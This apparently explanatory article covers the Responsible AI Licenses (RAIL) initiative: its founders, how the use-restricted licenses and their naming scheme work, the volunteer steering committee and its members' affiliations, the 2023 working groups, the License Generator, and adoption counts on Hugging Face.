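# Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL): the people, the volunteer structure and how license text is decided

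## What RAIL is and who founded it

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are a family of licenses that let people use AI software, such as a trained model or its source code, on condition that they don't use it for certain purposes. One early license forbids using the code to predict who will commit a crime or to set someone's insurance premium. RAIL is also the name of the small volunteer group that promotes the licenses. The group, which calls itself the RAIL Initiative, runs the website licenses.ai and says it was created in 2019. Its first members worked at IBM, Google, Microsoft and Northwestern University, and a patent lawyer wrote its first two licenses.

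### How the licenses work

A license for code or a model is a contract in which the owner (the licensor) permits other people to use it on stated terms. Common open source licenses set terms about copying and credit but let users put the software to any purpose. A RAIL license adds clauses that forbid named uses, called use restrictions or behavioral-use clauses. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, an August 2022 post by the RAIL Initiative, gives two requirements for a RAIL license. It must restrict certain applications, and it must require anyone who passes the artifact on, or builds something from it, to impose at least the same restrictions on the next user.

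The second part is important because most people use a model only through a product that somebody else built on it. *Responsible AI licenses*, Danish Contractor's article for the OECD's AI policy website, describes a company that fine-tunes (further trains) BLOOM to run a commercial chatbot. BLOOM is a large language model that the BigScience research collaboration released in July 2022 under a RAIL license, and the license treats the chatbot as a derivative of it. Among other things, the license forbids generating content automatically without a disclaimer, so the company has to disclose that a machine writes the chatbot's replies. When it sells the chatbot, it also has to put the same ban into its customers' contracts, even though those customers never dealt with BigScience. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* compares passing on prohibitions in this way to copyleft, which some open source licenses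 use to pass on freedoms by obliging anyone who modifies the code to share it on the same terms.

An OpenRAIL license is a RAIL license that also makes the artifact free and lets recipients reuse, sell and relicense it, provided they pass on the restrictions. A RAIL license without "Open" in its name can be much more restrictive. For instance, it may be proprietary or allow only research. Letters after the name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. A license that covers several lists the letters in that order, so a RAIL-MS license restricts a model and its source code.

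Despite their name, OpenRAIL licenses are not open source in the usual sense. The sixth principle of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition prohibits any restriction on the field in which people use the software. RAIL licenses are designed to restrict fields of use, so redrafting them could not resolve the conflict. The RAIL Initiative acknowledges in its FAQ that the licenses are not open source, but still considers them "open" because they allow all uses except the forbidden ones.

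### The founding

RAIL's cofounders met in the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), according to VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*. Brent Hecht, then an assistant professor at Northwestern, cochaired the academy. In March 2018, he co-wrote an essay there urging computer scientists to change peer review to reduce the harm their field does. Contractor worked at IBM Research in New Delhi, Julia Haines was a user experience researcher at Google in San Francisco, and Daniel McDuff was at Microsoft Research. The group spent most of a year talking with Christopher Hines, a patent lawyer at K&L Gates who, according to National Law Review, mostly builds and manages patent portfolios for technology companies. Hines wrote the first two licenses.

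That year of talks probably explains why sources give two dates. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, say such licenses were proposed in 2018, while Contractor and the Initiative itself say the group was created in 2019. The RAIL Initiative's news page lists the first prototype licenses under January 2019, and the source code license is dated 12 February 2019. Most of the year before that fell in 2018, so the idea and the drafting date from 2018, before the public launch in 2019.

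The word "cofounder" fits some of these five people better than others. VentureBeat named only Contractor as a cofounder, in its launch story and again in its *AI Weekly* column. *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence’s 2020 Fall Symposium Series*, by Ahmad, Bagchi and colleagues, describes Contractor, Haines and McDuff each as "a co-founder of RAIL" in its author notes. The three wrote the report's section on RAIL's own symposium, and authors usually supply such notes themselves, so this is probably how they saw their roles.

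Hecht can reasonably be called a founder, but the case is less clear. It rests on Hecht's presence at the start, and nobody has used the title. Ahmad and colleagues mention Hecht as a speaker and cochair of the symposium without calling Hecht a cofounder, but Hecht did not write any of the report and so had no author note that could include the title. At the launch, Hecht used "we" when speaking to VentureBeat about RAIL. In *Import AI 135*, a newsletter issue from the same month as the first license, Jack Clark (2019) described the people behind RAIL as some AI researchers, a patent attorney and Hecht, the only one Clark named.

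Of the five, Hines, a patent attorney, has the weakest claim to being a founder, despite having written the license texts. VentureBeat described talks between "the group" and Hines, which places Hines outside it. But Clark included Hines, and the law firm Slaughter and May, in *Responsible AI Licences*, counted lawyers as part of the team. Hines was soon clearly a member. The RAIL Initiative's *AAAI Spring Symposium 2020*, the first call for papers for the group's symposium, lists exactly these five people as the organizing committee, and *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) marks both Hecht and Hines as members of the Initiative. The RAIL Initiative's *RAIL Steering Committee* page, which calls nobody a founder, lists the other four but not Hines. The evidence supports calling Hines an early member and the author of the first licenses. Jenny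 Lee, an intellectual property attorney then at Google, was also an early member. The first call does not name Lee, but the RAIL Initiative's programme for November 2020 lists Lee among the organizers.

### Hines's two licenses

The end-user license covers customers who run a finished program, while the source code license covers developers who take the code and build on it. A vendor can add the end-user license to whatever agreement it already uses. Hines's source code license stays close to Apache 2.0, a widely used permissive open source license, apart from the restrictions. In an early *FAQ*, the RAIL Initiative advised developers to cite the source code license in every file and preferably in every function, because it relies on copyright.

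Version 1.0 of the RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2019) groups its restrictions under surveillance, computer-generated media, health care and crime. Users may not infer a person's name, race, religion or location, though they may infer age and medical conditions to make software more accessible. They may not produce lifelike video or audio of people without a caption, watermark or metadata marking it as generated. They also may not make diagnoses without human oversight or predict criminality, whether from faces, family history or brain scans.

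On paper, the penalties are severe. A licensor who finds a forbidden use may end the license, disable the software through built-in instructions, demand that the user return or destroy every copy, and post a notice of the violation for a year. The text contains at least one error. It says the notice will announce that "the Licensor" broke the license, where Hines must have meant the licensee. The error remains in version 1.1, the *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022). Version 1.1 mainly changed how restrictions are passed on. In 2019, a developer who redistributed the code had to include a copy of the license. From November 2022, the developer also had to write the restrictions into any later agreement as an enforceable term, which brought the license into line with the definition the Initiative had published that August.

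### Why licenses, and what could go wrong

Contractor's main complaint at the launch was about the many ethical guidelines that companies and institutes had published. Contractor told VentureBeat that they amount to a promise nobody can enforce. A license can at least be the basis of a lawsuit. The founders also wanted researchers to keep some control over the code they release. On its website, the RAIL Initiative gives the example of an AI tool that speeds up cancer diagnosis but can also power a surveillance system. Researchers who publish the code can't control which way it is used, but withholding it deprives science of their work. Hecht told VentureBeat of growing up with the view that open source was an unquestionable good, and said that many people had since come to see that openness can do harm. The founders aimed first at researchers who release code with their papers at the big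 machine learning conferences.

They gave two examples of what they wanted to stop: an insurer using a fitness app to raise its customers' premiums, and someone turning a camera filter into a deepfake tool. Both correspond to clauses in the 2019 text.

Hines was more guarded than the researchers, and told VentureBeat to expect "several legal challenges" because RAIL was trying to control behavior through intellectual property and contract law. Clark objected that malicious people will ignore a license. That objection applies far more to an anonymous maker of deepfakes than to an insurer, which has assets, a reputation and a legal department that reads license terms before anyone installs the software. A RAIL license is therefore much more likely to restrain ordinary companies than bad actors, even before any court rules on Hines's clauses.

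### The meetings of 2019 and 2020

The team spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2019. The Initiative lists this under June, but the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the dates as 28 to 31 May (ITU, 2019). The team also planned its own symposium at Stanford in March 2020, as part of a series run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organizers asked for case studies of misuse in surveillance, media and security, and hoped to turn them into licenses for particular fields. The pandemic closed the campus to meetings, and AAAI moved the series to November.

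RAIL held a symposium online on 11 and 12 November 2020, with 29 specialists in AI and law. In one brainstorming session, participants raised the case of lip-reading software, an assistive technology that an employer could use against its own staff. Ahmad and colleagues report that another session ended mostly in questions. Participants asked whether some body should keep a standard library of restrictions for people to insert into a template, and whether a community could enforce the clauses so that licensors need not depend on courts alone.

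### The 2022 paper

The fullest argument for RAIL licenses is *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, a paper published in June 2022 at FAccT, an ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. An early version dates from 2020. Contractor and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee how others will use their models, since much the same architecture can find tumors in mammograms or identify faces, depending on the images in its training set. Guidelines are not binding, and legislation arrives late. Some companies hold their models back, as OpenAI did when it released only a small version of GPT-2, but then other researchers lose the benefit of the work. The paper proposes licensing as a middle course. The law already lets owners attach conditions to the use of their intellectual property and sue violators for breach of contract as well as infringement.

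To show that this can be done, Contractor and colleagues turn existing documents into license clauses. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, says people should know when an AI system made a decision about them, so they write a clause requiring the licensee to tell them. They draw narrower terms from IBM's FactSheets, which record a model's training data and weaknesses. For example, one weather model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States and does badly elsewhere, so its license would forbid using it for forecasts outside that region.

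The narrow clauses are more convincing, because a court could easily decide whether someone had forecast the weather in Texas. The paper's sample license also forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", but most propagandists can presumably persuade themselves that what they spread is not propaganda. Contractor and colleagues point out the same problem in the older license for the data format JSON, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". They note that most users can persuade themselves that they are not evil.

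Contractor and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses in their paper. They thought the greatest was perhaps the difficulty of getting people to adopt the licenses, because permissive licenses tend to attract more contributors and developers already struggle to understand license terms. McDuff and colleagues later estimated, however, that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licenses of this kind by the end of 2023. Incompatibility with some open source code is harder to overcome. The GPL version 3, a major copyleft license, forbids anyone to add restrictions, so a developer who builds on GPL code cannot put a RAIL license on the result. Apache 2.0 does allow it. Contractor and colleagues also acknowledged that people who reject a license's terms go without the technology, which may entrench the power of those who own it.

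Contractor and colleagues want each developer to be able to define responsible use for themselves, but they also fear that many custom licenses would cause confusion and create more work for lawyers. They suggest standard clauses for developers to choose from, which would limit that freedom.

The case is weakest on enforcement. A volunteer who shares a model online has little hope of suing a large corporation and may never find out about a violation. Contractor and colleagues grant that unenforced licenses could worsen "ethics washing", a charge the founders had brought against guidelines. They propose public lists of violators and free legal help. They also observe that a company offering its model only through an online service can cut off violators, though this doesn't help a developer who has already released a model for download. Three years later, in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking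 Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) were still asking for ways to find out whether users keep to the terms.

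## The steering committee, its later members and their employers

Eleven volunteers make up RAIL's steering committee, which reviews proposals for new working groups. The RAIL Initiative's team page, in a copy dated 11 July 2026, lists Contractor, McDuff, Haines, Hecht, Joseph Lindley, Hanlin Li, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Nick Vincent, Tim Korjakow, Jenny Lee and Jesse Josua Benjamin. The first four were there at the launch, and the other seven joined later.

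Three of the eleven members work on machine learning. Contractor builds systems that answer questions and hold conversations. McDuff studies how computers can read facial expressions and take physiological measurements from video. Korjakow's subjects include federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices. Haines, Hecht, Li and Vincent work in or near human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them. Li and Vincent study data that the public produces, such as ratings and social media comments, and who benefits from it. Lindley and Benjamin are design researchers, and Benjamin also draws on the philosophy of technology. Only Lee and Muñoz Ferrandis are lawyers.

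At least four of the seven later members already had a connection to the founders. Li and Vincent worked at Northwestern, as Hecht did, when the three co-wrote the 2022 paper. Lindley belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, where the founders met. Muñoz Ferrandis worked with Contractor on BigScience's license. The committee therefore probably grew through acquaintance, and the team page describes no election or application process. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of a study of how developers use these licenses, calls for people from a wider range of backgrounds to help design them, but the committee is still mostly academics.

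The team page lists no titles. Contractor's October 2022 article for the OECD's AI policy website described its author as "chair of the RAIL Initiative". In March 2024, VentureBeat called both Contractor and McDuff co-chair. McDuff may have become co-chair between those dates, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

Parts of the page are years old. It still lists Muñoz Ferrandis at Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest website for sharing AI models, though he had moved to a company of his own by 2024. It describes Li as an "incoming" assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, Vincent as a postdoc and Korjakow as a master's student. Such positions are usually short, so those entries are probably out of date too. The page gives no employer for Contractor. The entry *Danish Contractor* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists an affiliation with IBM Research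 AI in New Delhi and includes a paper from 2026. But the affiliation is undated, so it is only moderate evidence that Contractor still works there.

### Jenny Lee

Lee began as a patent litigator, then advised and negotiated deals for large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Google. More recently she has led legal and compliance teams at start-ups. She co-wrote the 2022 paper, the August 2022 post that set out the naming scheme for RAIL licenses, and the 2024 study. RAIL also credits her as a contributor to its license generator, a web tool that assembles a license from the restrictions a developer picks.

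Lee is the sole named author of one post on RAIL's blog, *Some Context for AI Developers* (August 2023). It is a guide to the lawsuits that AI companies had begun to face, written for developers who wondered whether they might be sued next. Lee was skeptical of some of the copyright claims. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on its photographs. Lee thought Getty would struggle to show that the generator often produced copies, because most of the generator's interesting images are mixtures of many sources. Getty would also have to overcome recent court decisions that widened fair use, the American rule allowing some copying without permission. If the copyright claims failed, Lee expected the plaintiffs to turn to unfair competition. The central question would then be whether people who post images online implicitly permit others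 to scrape them.

Lee's discussion of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, bears most directly on RAIL. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot was trained on their public code, but they didn't sue for copyright infringement. Lee thought this made sense because they had released their code under open source licenses, which generally don't restrict how people use it, so they could complain only that Copilot left out the credit those licenses require. If Lee is right, developers who choose an ordinary open source license give up most of their power to object to a use they dislike. Use restrictions are supposed to preserve that power.

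Her explanation is probably incomplete. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking an open source license's conditions about giving credit can be copyright infringement. The programmers could have tried that argument, so they may have had tactical reasons for leaving it out.

Lee advised developers to find out where a dataset came from, who compiled it and why, and whether its terms allow only research. She considered data licensed specifically for AI training the safest. Scraped data carries a risk of lawsuits, and a company's ability to bear that risk depends on its resources. She also told developers to register their copyrights early, since in the United States an owner who registers late can lose the ability to recover statutory damages and legal fees. She did not recommend a RAIL license in the post, which mostly covers the data a developer takes in. RAIL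 licenses govern what happens to a model after its release.

### Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis

Before working on RAIL, Muñoz Ferrandis researched open source and technical standards for his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. According to his OECD profile, he then advised the OECD on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, before joining Hugging Face as its counsel for technology and regulation. He also co-chaired BigScience's legal and ethical working group. The OECD lists an October 2022 article on RAIL licenses under his name. It appears to be the same article that names Contractor as its author, so the two probably wrote it together.

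He has since cofounded Alinia AI, where he is chief operating officer. Preqin's investment database profile, *Alinia AI, Inc*, dates the company to 2023 and reports that it raised $7.5 million in December 2025. Alinia sells software that monitors and constrains AI output, mainly to companies in regulated industries. In Capital Riesgo's *Mouro Capital leads a 7.5M funding round in Alinia AI*, Muñoz Ferrandis argues that generic safeguards miss violations specific to a company's business and jurisdiction. RAIL's researchers make a similar case for letting developers tailor their license restrictions. Alinia's software is meant to detect and block outputs that a license can only forbid.

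Muñoz Ferrandis made his fullest public case for the licenses in a May 2023 column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. He starts from the idea that a license sends a message. Developers who choose the GPL are telling others to share their improvements in return, and most programmers understand this whether or not they know the legal terms. Developers who choose the MIT license, a short permissive one, ask for little more than a copyright notice. He imagines the message of an open source license on an AI model as "Do whatever you want with it, I don't care?", and admits that this is a caricature. He argues that developers would use an OpenRAIL license to tell users which uses worry them, and that in time those worries would become norms that people respect without going to court.

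The second part of his argument is that everyone who passes the restrictions on with a model also becomes a licensor and can enforce them. If a university releases a model, a company adapts it and a hospital buys the result, the company can act against the hospital even if the university has never heard of the hospital. Muñoz Ferrandis calls this decentralized control. He stresses that licensors can enforce the restrictions but don't have to, and that the licenses will never give anyone complete control over later uses.

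This increases the number of people who could enforce a restriction, but gives few of them a reason to. The company in the example would have to sue its own customer over a clause somebody else wrote, and would pay the legal costs while the public got most of the benefit. The arrangement is still better than leaving all enforcement to the university, because the company is the party most likely to know what the hospital is doing. It would work best where a breach also threatens the seller's reputation.

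Muñoz Ferrandis had already defended the licenses before a less friendly audience, on a panel in October 2022 (transcribed in the Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*). He said that RAIL licenses were no "silver bullet" but that deterring even a small share of misuse would be a gain. He also said developers had an economic incentive to use them. A July 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act would have spared developers of general-purpose systems some costly obligations if they explicitly ruled out high-risk uses, which they could do in a license. He thought compliance might otherwise cost tens or hundreds of thousands. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models.

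The other lawyers on the panel doubted that copyright could do this. Kat Walsh, general counsel of Creative Commons, whose licenses people use to share writing and images, had once believed that licenses could build norms. She had become skeptical, partly because many people who care about the norms have never read the licenses. Creative Commons now encourages good practice, such as crediting the source of a dataset, outside its license texts. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that a license cannot stop a use that copyright law already allows. Luis Villa, a lawyer who has helped draft several open source licenses, was more favorable. He thought license terms could work well against governments and large companies, whose lawyers read them, but poorly against individuals.

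Kat Walsh's objection is the most damaging to the argument about norms because it comes from experience with licenses that millions of people use. Muñoz Ferrandis could reply that programmers know what the GPL stands for without reading it, but the GPL has one simple message. RAIL licenses differ in what they forbid, so someone who sees "RAIL" on a model learns that some uses are prohibited but has to read the license to find out which. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from licenses of this kind into 22 types and found a ban on military surveillance in only two of the licenses.

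### What an employer's name shows

An employer can be connected with RAIL by paying a member's salary, endorsing the licenses, or working with RAIL as an institution. Research papers print each author's employer beside the name, so readers can easily mistake employment for endorsement or an institutional relationship. The affiliations that committee members gave on the 2022 and 2024 papers are weak evidence of either.

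| Committee member | Field | Contractor and colleagues (2022) | McDuff and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Machine learning | IBM Research AI | None printed |
| McDuff | Machine learning | Microsoft Research | RAIL, University of Washington |
| Korjakow | Machine learning | Not an author | RAIL, Technical University of Berlin |
| Haines | Human-computer interaction | RAIL | Not an author |
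| Hecht | Human-computer interaction | Northwestern University | Not an author |
| Li | Human-computer interaction | Northwestern University | Not an author |
| Vincent | Human-computer interaction | Northwestern University | Not an author |
| Lindley | Design research | Not an author | RAIL, Lancaster University |
| Benjamin | Design research | Not an author | RAIL, Lancaster University |
| Lee | Law | RAIL | RAIL |
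| Muñoz Ferrandis | Law | Not an author | Alinia AI |

RAIL describes itself as a volunteer group, so "RAIL" in this table can't be read as an employer. Haines and Lee had both worked at Google during RAIL's early years, but in 2022 they listed only RAIL. They may have left Google by then or wanted to show that they were writing for themselves. Contractor listed IBM in 2022 but no affiliation in 2024, when the correspondence address was an Outlook account. dblp still connects Contractor with IBM.

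The label doesn't reliably show who is a member either. Muñoz Ferrandis is on the committee but gave only his company as his affiliation. On the 2022 paper, an asterisk marks Contractor, McDuff, Hines and Hecht as members of RAIL. Li and Vincent have neither an asterisk nor a RAIL affiliation, so they probably joined after helping to write the paper.

An employer may gain influence through the salary it pays, and the 2022 paper contains one visible trace of such influence. One of its two case studies turns IBM's FactSheets into license clauses, and the acknowledgments thank Michael Hind, who helped create FactSheets, for feedback. Contractor presumably knew the format from working at IBM. But the case study focuses on the models' weaknesses, so it does little to promote IBM. It shows that Contractor's job shaped the choice of examples, and gives no sign that IBM shaped the licenses.

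Endorsements are harder to find. RAIL's home page includes praise from Mary Gray of Microsoft Research, but that is one researcher's opinion and doesn't commit Microsoft. An article on the OECD's website argues that RAIL licenses fit the OECD's principles for AI, but it carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the OECD's.

RAIL has at least one direct tie to an institution. In its August 2022 post on naming, the RAIL Initiative mentions work with the standards body IEEE-SA on a standard for these licenses. A standards body that hosts such work gives it a procedure and some credibility, but doesn't necessarily recommend adopting the licenses.

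### Hugging Face

Hugging Face has been closer to RAIL than any other company. It led BigScience, and it employed Muñoz Ferrandis while he worked on the licenses. According to an older speaker biography from PLI, a legal education body, he "drives the efforts on Responsible AI Licensing" at Hugging Face. This work was therefore part of his job, and for a time the company was in effect paying for some of RAIL's legal work. His 2023 column lists both RAIL and Hugging Face as his affiliations. Yacine Jernite, a Hugging Face researcher who is not on the committee, reviewed the column and co-wrote the 2024 study.

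The company's website, the Hub, is also the main outlet for the licenses. Developers who upload a model there can choose from a menu that includes several OpenRAIL licenses. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models under RAIL licenses on the Hub in September 2022, about 1% of licensed models. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24%, and only Apache licenses were more common. Measured by downloads, RAIL licenses came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

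Stable Diffusion explains this growth better than the menu does. The menu makes a RAIL license easy to choose, but it makes competing licenses just as easy to choose, so it can't explain most of the growth. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under an OpenRAIL license in August 2022, and anyone who published a modified version had to keep the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues also attribute the growth to a few prominent projects and the models derived from them, and they found that RAIL licenses were most common on text-to-image models. Many of the developers who published those models probably never compared licenses.

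Hugging Face's menu includes licenses that forbid nothing as well as licenses that forbid a great deal, so a place on it is weak evidence of endorsement. The company also paid Muñoz Ferrandis for time he spent on RAILs, which is better evidence that it wanted them to exist. He told the Open Source Initiative's panel that the BigScience license addressed concerns in the BigScience community's ethical charter, which suggests that the wish for such licenses didn't come only from Hugging Face's management.

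Hugging Face may have its greatest influence on enforcement. In its FAQ, the RAIL Initiative advises developers who find a model that breaks their license to contact the person responsible, then ask the hosting platform to take the model down. A takedown may be the only remedy that works for a developer who can't afford a lawsuit. Hugging Face decides whether to remove a model from the Hub, and RAIL has no say in that decision.

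On its home page, FAQ and team page, RAIL announces no partnership or other agreement with Hugging Face and reserves no committee seat for the company. Muñoz Ferrandis stayed on the committee's list after he left Hugging Face, so he evidently held his place as an individual.

### Legal form and money

RAIL's home page calls the group a "volunteer driven initiative". VentureBeat called it "not-for-profit" in 2024, but that describes an aim and doesn't establish that anyone has registered a charity or company. The same article wrongly says that plain RAIL licenses contain no behavioral-use clauses, so its description of RAIL's legal form deserves little weight.

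The home page, the FAQ and the team page name no legal entity and contain no bylaws, terms of office, procedure for choosing or removing committee members, financial accounts or rule on conflicts of interest. In the FAQ, the "RAIL Initiative" disclaims liability for its licenses and states that it is not a law firm. If the RAIL Initiative is not a registered body, it's unclear whom the disclaimer protects other than the volunteers.

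A rule on conflicts of interest would be useful, because several members have worked for companies that release AI models or depend on other people's, and a restriction that suits one company may hurt its competitor. Muñoz Ferrandis now runs a business that benefits when companies worry about what their models produce. There is no sign that any member has changed a license to suit an employer. But without published declarations of interest, outsiders have to piece together members' interests from bylines and old biographies.

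Little is documented about RAIL's funding either. Contractor and colleagues declared "no additional sources of funding" for the 2022 paper. The declaration covers only that paper, and "additional" presumably means beyond the salaries that the authors' employers already paid. They also thanked Stephen Ibaraki, a venture capitalist whose praise appears on RAIL's home page, for "continuous support", but didn't specify what kind. RAIL may need very little money, since all it visibly uses is a website and its members' time.

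The website shows the limits of that arrangement. The newest post in a November 2025 copy of RAIL's blog is from March 2024. The RAIL Initiative's home page still invites volunteers to use a contact form, but in September 2026 the form displayed only an error message asking the site's owner to choose where to store submissions.

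## The working groups and what they produced

In January 2023, the RAIL Initiative tried to recruit people beyond the founders' acquaintances. BigScience and Stability AI had recently released prominent models under OpenRAIL licenses, and questions about enforcement and compatibility were increasing. The initiative's *Call for Participation* invited the public to form "self-organized working groups" and proposed three. The tooling and procedural governance group would build software to help people choose the licenses and comply with them. The licensing and legal group would draft and interpret clauses, and the advocacy and public policy group would promote the licenses to institutions and the public.

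### The January 2023 call

Volunteers joined by filling out a form, which gave them access to RAIL's Slack workspace. They then picked a group and either helped with a project or started one. Each group could have one or more chairs, and all the groups would report their progress at a quarterly community meeting. Anyone who wanted a new group could post a short proposal on Slack with the group's aim and possible projects. The steering committee would review these proposals regularly and contact the people involved about next steps.

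RAIL left most questions of authority open, including who appoints a chair, whether members vote, on what grounds the committee might reject a proposal, and how a group's work becomes RAIL policy. If half the legal group had disliked a draft clause against face recognition, the call would have given them no procedure for settling the dispute or for adding the clause to RAIL's own licenses. Such gaps are normal in a young volunteer project, and the team said its planning was at an early stage. The gaps became more important once the tooling group released a product with compulsory clauses.

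The table below compares the proposed projects with the publicly visible results. Volunteers may have done more on Slack, where outsiders can't see it.

| Group | Proposed project | Visible result |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | License generator | Released in March 2024 |
| Tooling | Tool to find RAIL licenses and compare their clauses | Comparisons in two papers, but no tool |
| Tooling | Detection of conflicting clauses | None from RAIL; outside researchers built similar tools |
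| Tooling | Processes for managing intellectual property jointly | None |
| Legal | Open library of use restrictions, sorted by field | 25 clauses inside the generator |
| Legal | Guidance on enforcement, compatibility and drafting | Some advice in RAIL's FAQ |
| Legal | Licenses for datasets and machine learning libraries | None |
| Advocacy | Posts, workshops and papers | Writing and interviews by individual members |
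| Advocacy | Legal hackathons and work with public institutions | None |
| Advocacy | Public place to report misuse | None |

On 9 March 2023, seven weeks after the call, RAIL announced the AI Pubs licenses, for researchers who publish a model or source code. The RAIL Initiative credits the announcement to its whole team, but people already in RAIL probably did most of the work, since new volunteers had little time to organize themselves and draft a license. On its *AI Licenses* page, the Initiative asks anyone planning to use one to fill out a feedback form, so the public could comment on the text after its release.

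The advocacy group's work is the hardest to find. Its members promoted the licenses, but under their own names, and Contractor's article for the OECD's website came out three months before the group existed. RAIL had also promised each group a page on its website, but in November 2025 the site's menu listed none.

### The License Generator

The License Generator is the only product on RAIL's blog that the Initiative credits to a working group. Scott Cambo and Benjamin co-led the tooling group, and Korjakow was the lead developer. Cambo is not on the steering committee, so a volunteer evidently didn't have to be on the committee to lead a group.

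The generator is a free web tool for people who want a custom license but have no lawyer. It works in four steps:

1. The developer chooses a license type: OpenRAIL, plain RAIL or ResearchRAIL, which allows only research.
2. The developer selects what to license: a model, source code, an application or some combination.
3. The developer adds optional restrictions from a menu, and they appear in a live preview of the license.
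4. The developer downloads the text, along with icons for the restricted fields and a QR code that links to the finished license.

RAIL's launch post wrongly said that plain RAIL licenses "not include behavioral-use clauses", which is probably the source of the same mistake in VentureBeat's *New open license generator helps ensure responsible AI use*. Plain RAIL licenses do include such clauses. The ccBT (2025) license, which the tool produced for a BitTorrent project, has two dozen use restrictions and also forbids users to redistribute the software or make anything derived from it. OpenRAIL would have allowed both, so the choice of license type in the first step matters at least as much as the menu of restrictions.

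Each license carries its creation date, a unique ID and a Git hash. Programmers use Git to record successive versions of their code, and it identifies each version by a hash, a string of characters computed from that version's contents. Because the generator's code is public, anyone who receives a license can look up its hash and find the exact template behind it.

Each ID refers to one license. The generator's database stores that license's full text and the restrictions the developer chose, and the QR code links to that copy. If a licensor deleted the ban on weapons after downloading the text, a recipient could catch the change by comparing the two versions. This works only while somebody keeps the database online, but the hash would remain useful as long as a copy of the code survived.

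The generator makes ten clauses compulsory. Among other things, they forbid discrimination, use in law enforcement, deceptive falsehoods, imitating people without consent, and weaponry or warfare. A developer who is happy for the police or the army to use a model can't remove the clauses that forbid this.

McDuff and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that the compulsory clauses came from an analysis of existing RAIL licenses. The choice must also have involved judgment, because the generator makes the weapons ban compulsory and the ban on breaking the law optional, although almost all the licenses they studied forbade breaking the law and only some restricted military uses. The tool's designers thus made a policy decision for everyone who uses it, and RAIL hasn't published a procedure for such decisions. McDuff and colleagues accept that users' selections suggest the list may need revision.

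By 16 May 2025, people had generated 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. ResearchRAIL was the most popular type. More than half of the licenses covered models and nearly half covered source code. Users include AMD, for a text-to-video model, and Roblox, for a model that makes 3D objects.

About half of the users added optional clauses, and no single optional clause appeared in more than a quarter of the licenses. That is encouraging for standardization, because the 15 optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations and RAIL could have ended up with hundreds of different licenses. The wording of each clause is the same in every license, so a lawyer who has learned the 25 clauses can read any generated license quickly.

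### The case for standard clauses

The tooling group's leaders and several other RAIL members argued for such a tool in a 2024 position paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted licenses on Hugging Face, compared the clauses of seven licenses and interviewed four people who had released AI projects under licenses of this kind. Two ran AI start-ups, one was a research scientist and one directed AI work.

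The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about its misuse, and existing licenses didn't quite fit. One roboticist wanted to forbid the physical destruction of people or property, which a chatbot license has little reason to mention. But they lacked the legal skill to write a new license, and one interviewee decided against modifying an existing one because users would struggle to tell the versions apart. The interviewees liked the idea of a questionnaire with boxes to tick.

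Two of the researchers compared the licenses by independently labeling each clause with the use it restricts. The licenses overlapped heavily on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. They often forbid much the same thing in different words, so McDuff and colleagues argue for "standardized customization", in which developers choose from clauses with fixed wording.

The comparison supports the case for fixed wording well. The interviews are weaker evidence, because all four people had already adopted such a license. Someone who had considered one and chosen Apache instead might have named a different obstacle that no generator could fix, such as customers who refuse any use restriction.

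### How many models use the licenses

According to McDuff and colleagues, RAIL licenses grew from 10% of licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2023 to 24% a year later.

Two counts from 2025 agree closely. In slides titled *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025), the Critical Science Reading Group counted 77,022 models with an OpenRAIL-family label on 12 June 2025. McDuff and colleagues put RAIL licenses at 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, or roughly 78,000. The number of RAIL-licensed models had therefore nearly doubled since January 2024, while their share of licensed models had halved. Open source licenses accounted for 61.5% of licensed models.

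The reading group's total is 4.3% of all models on Hugging Face, because most models there declare no license. The generator's 308 licenses are also few compared with 77,000. Nearly all the adoption comes from ready-made texts such as the Stable Diffusion license, and very little from RAIL's working groups.

Downloads may show a different trend from model counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licenses allowing any use are losing share of downloads on Hugging Face, mainly to licenses with acceptable-use policies. Companies such as Meta and Google write such policies for their own models. Use restrictions therefore seem to be spreading even as RAIL licenses lose ground.

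### Tracking whether users comply

The 2025 paper, by McDuff, Korjakow, Kevin Klyman and Contractor, moves from choosing licenses to checking compliance with them. Open source projects look for violations with automated scanners, manual code review and community reports. McDuff and colleagues point out that a scanner may find a model in a product without showing what the product is for.

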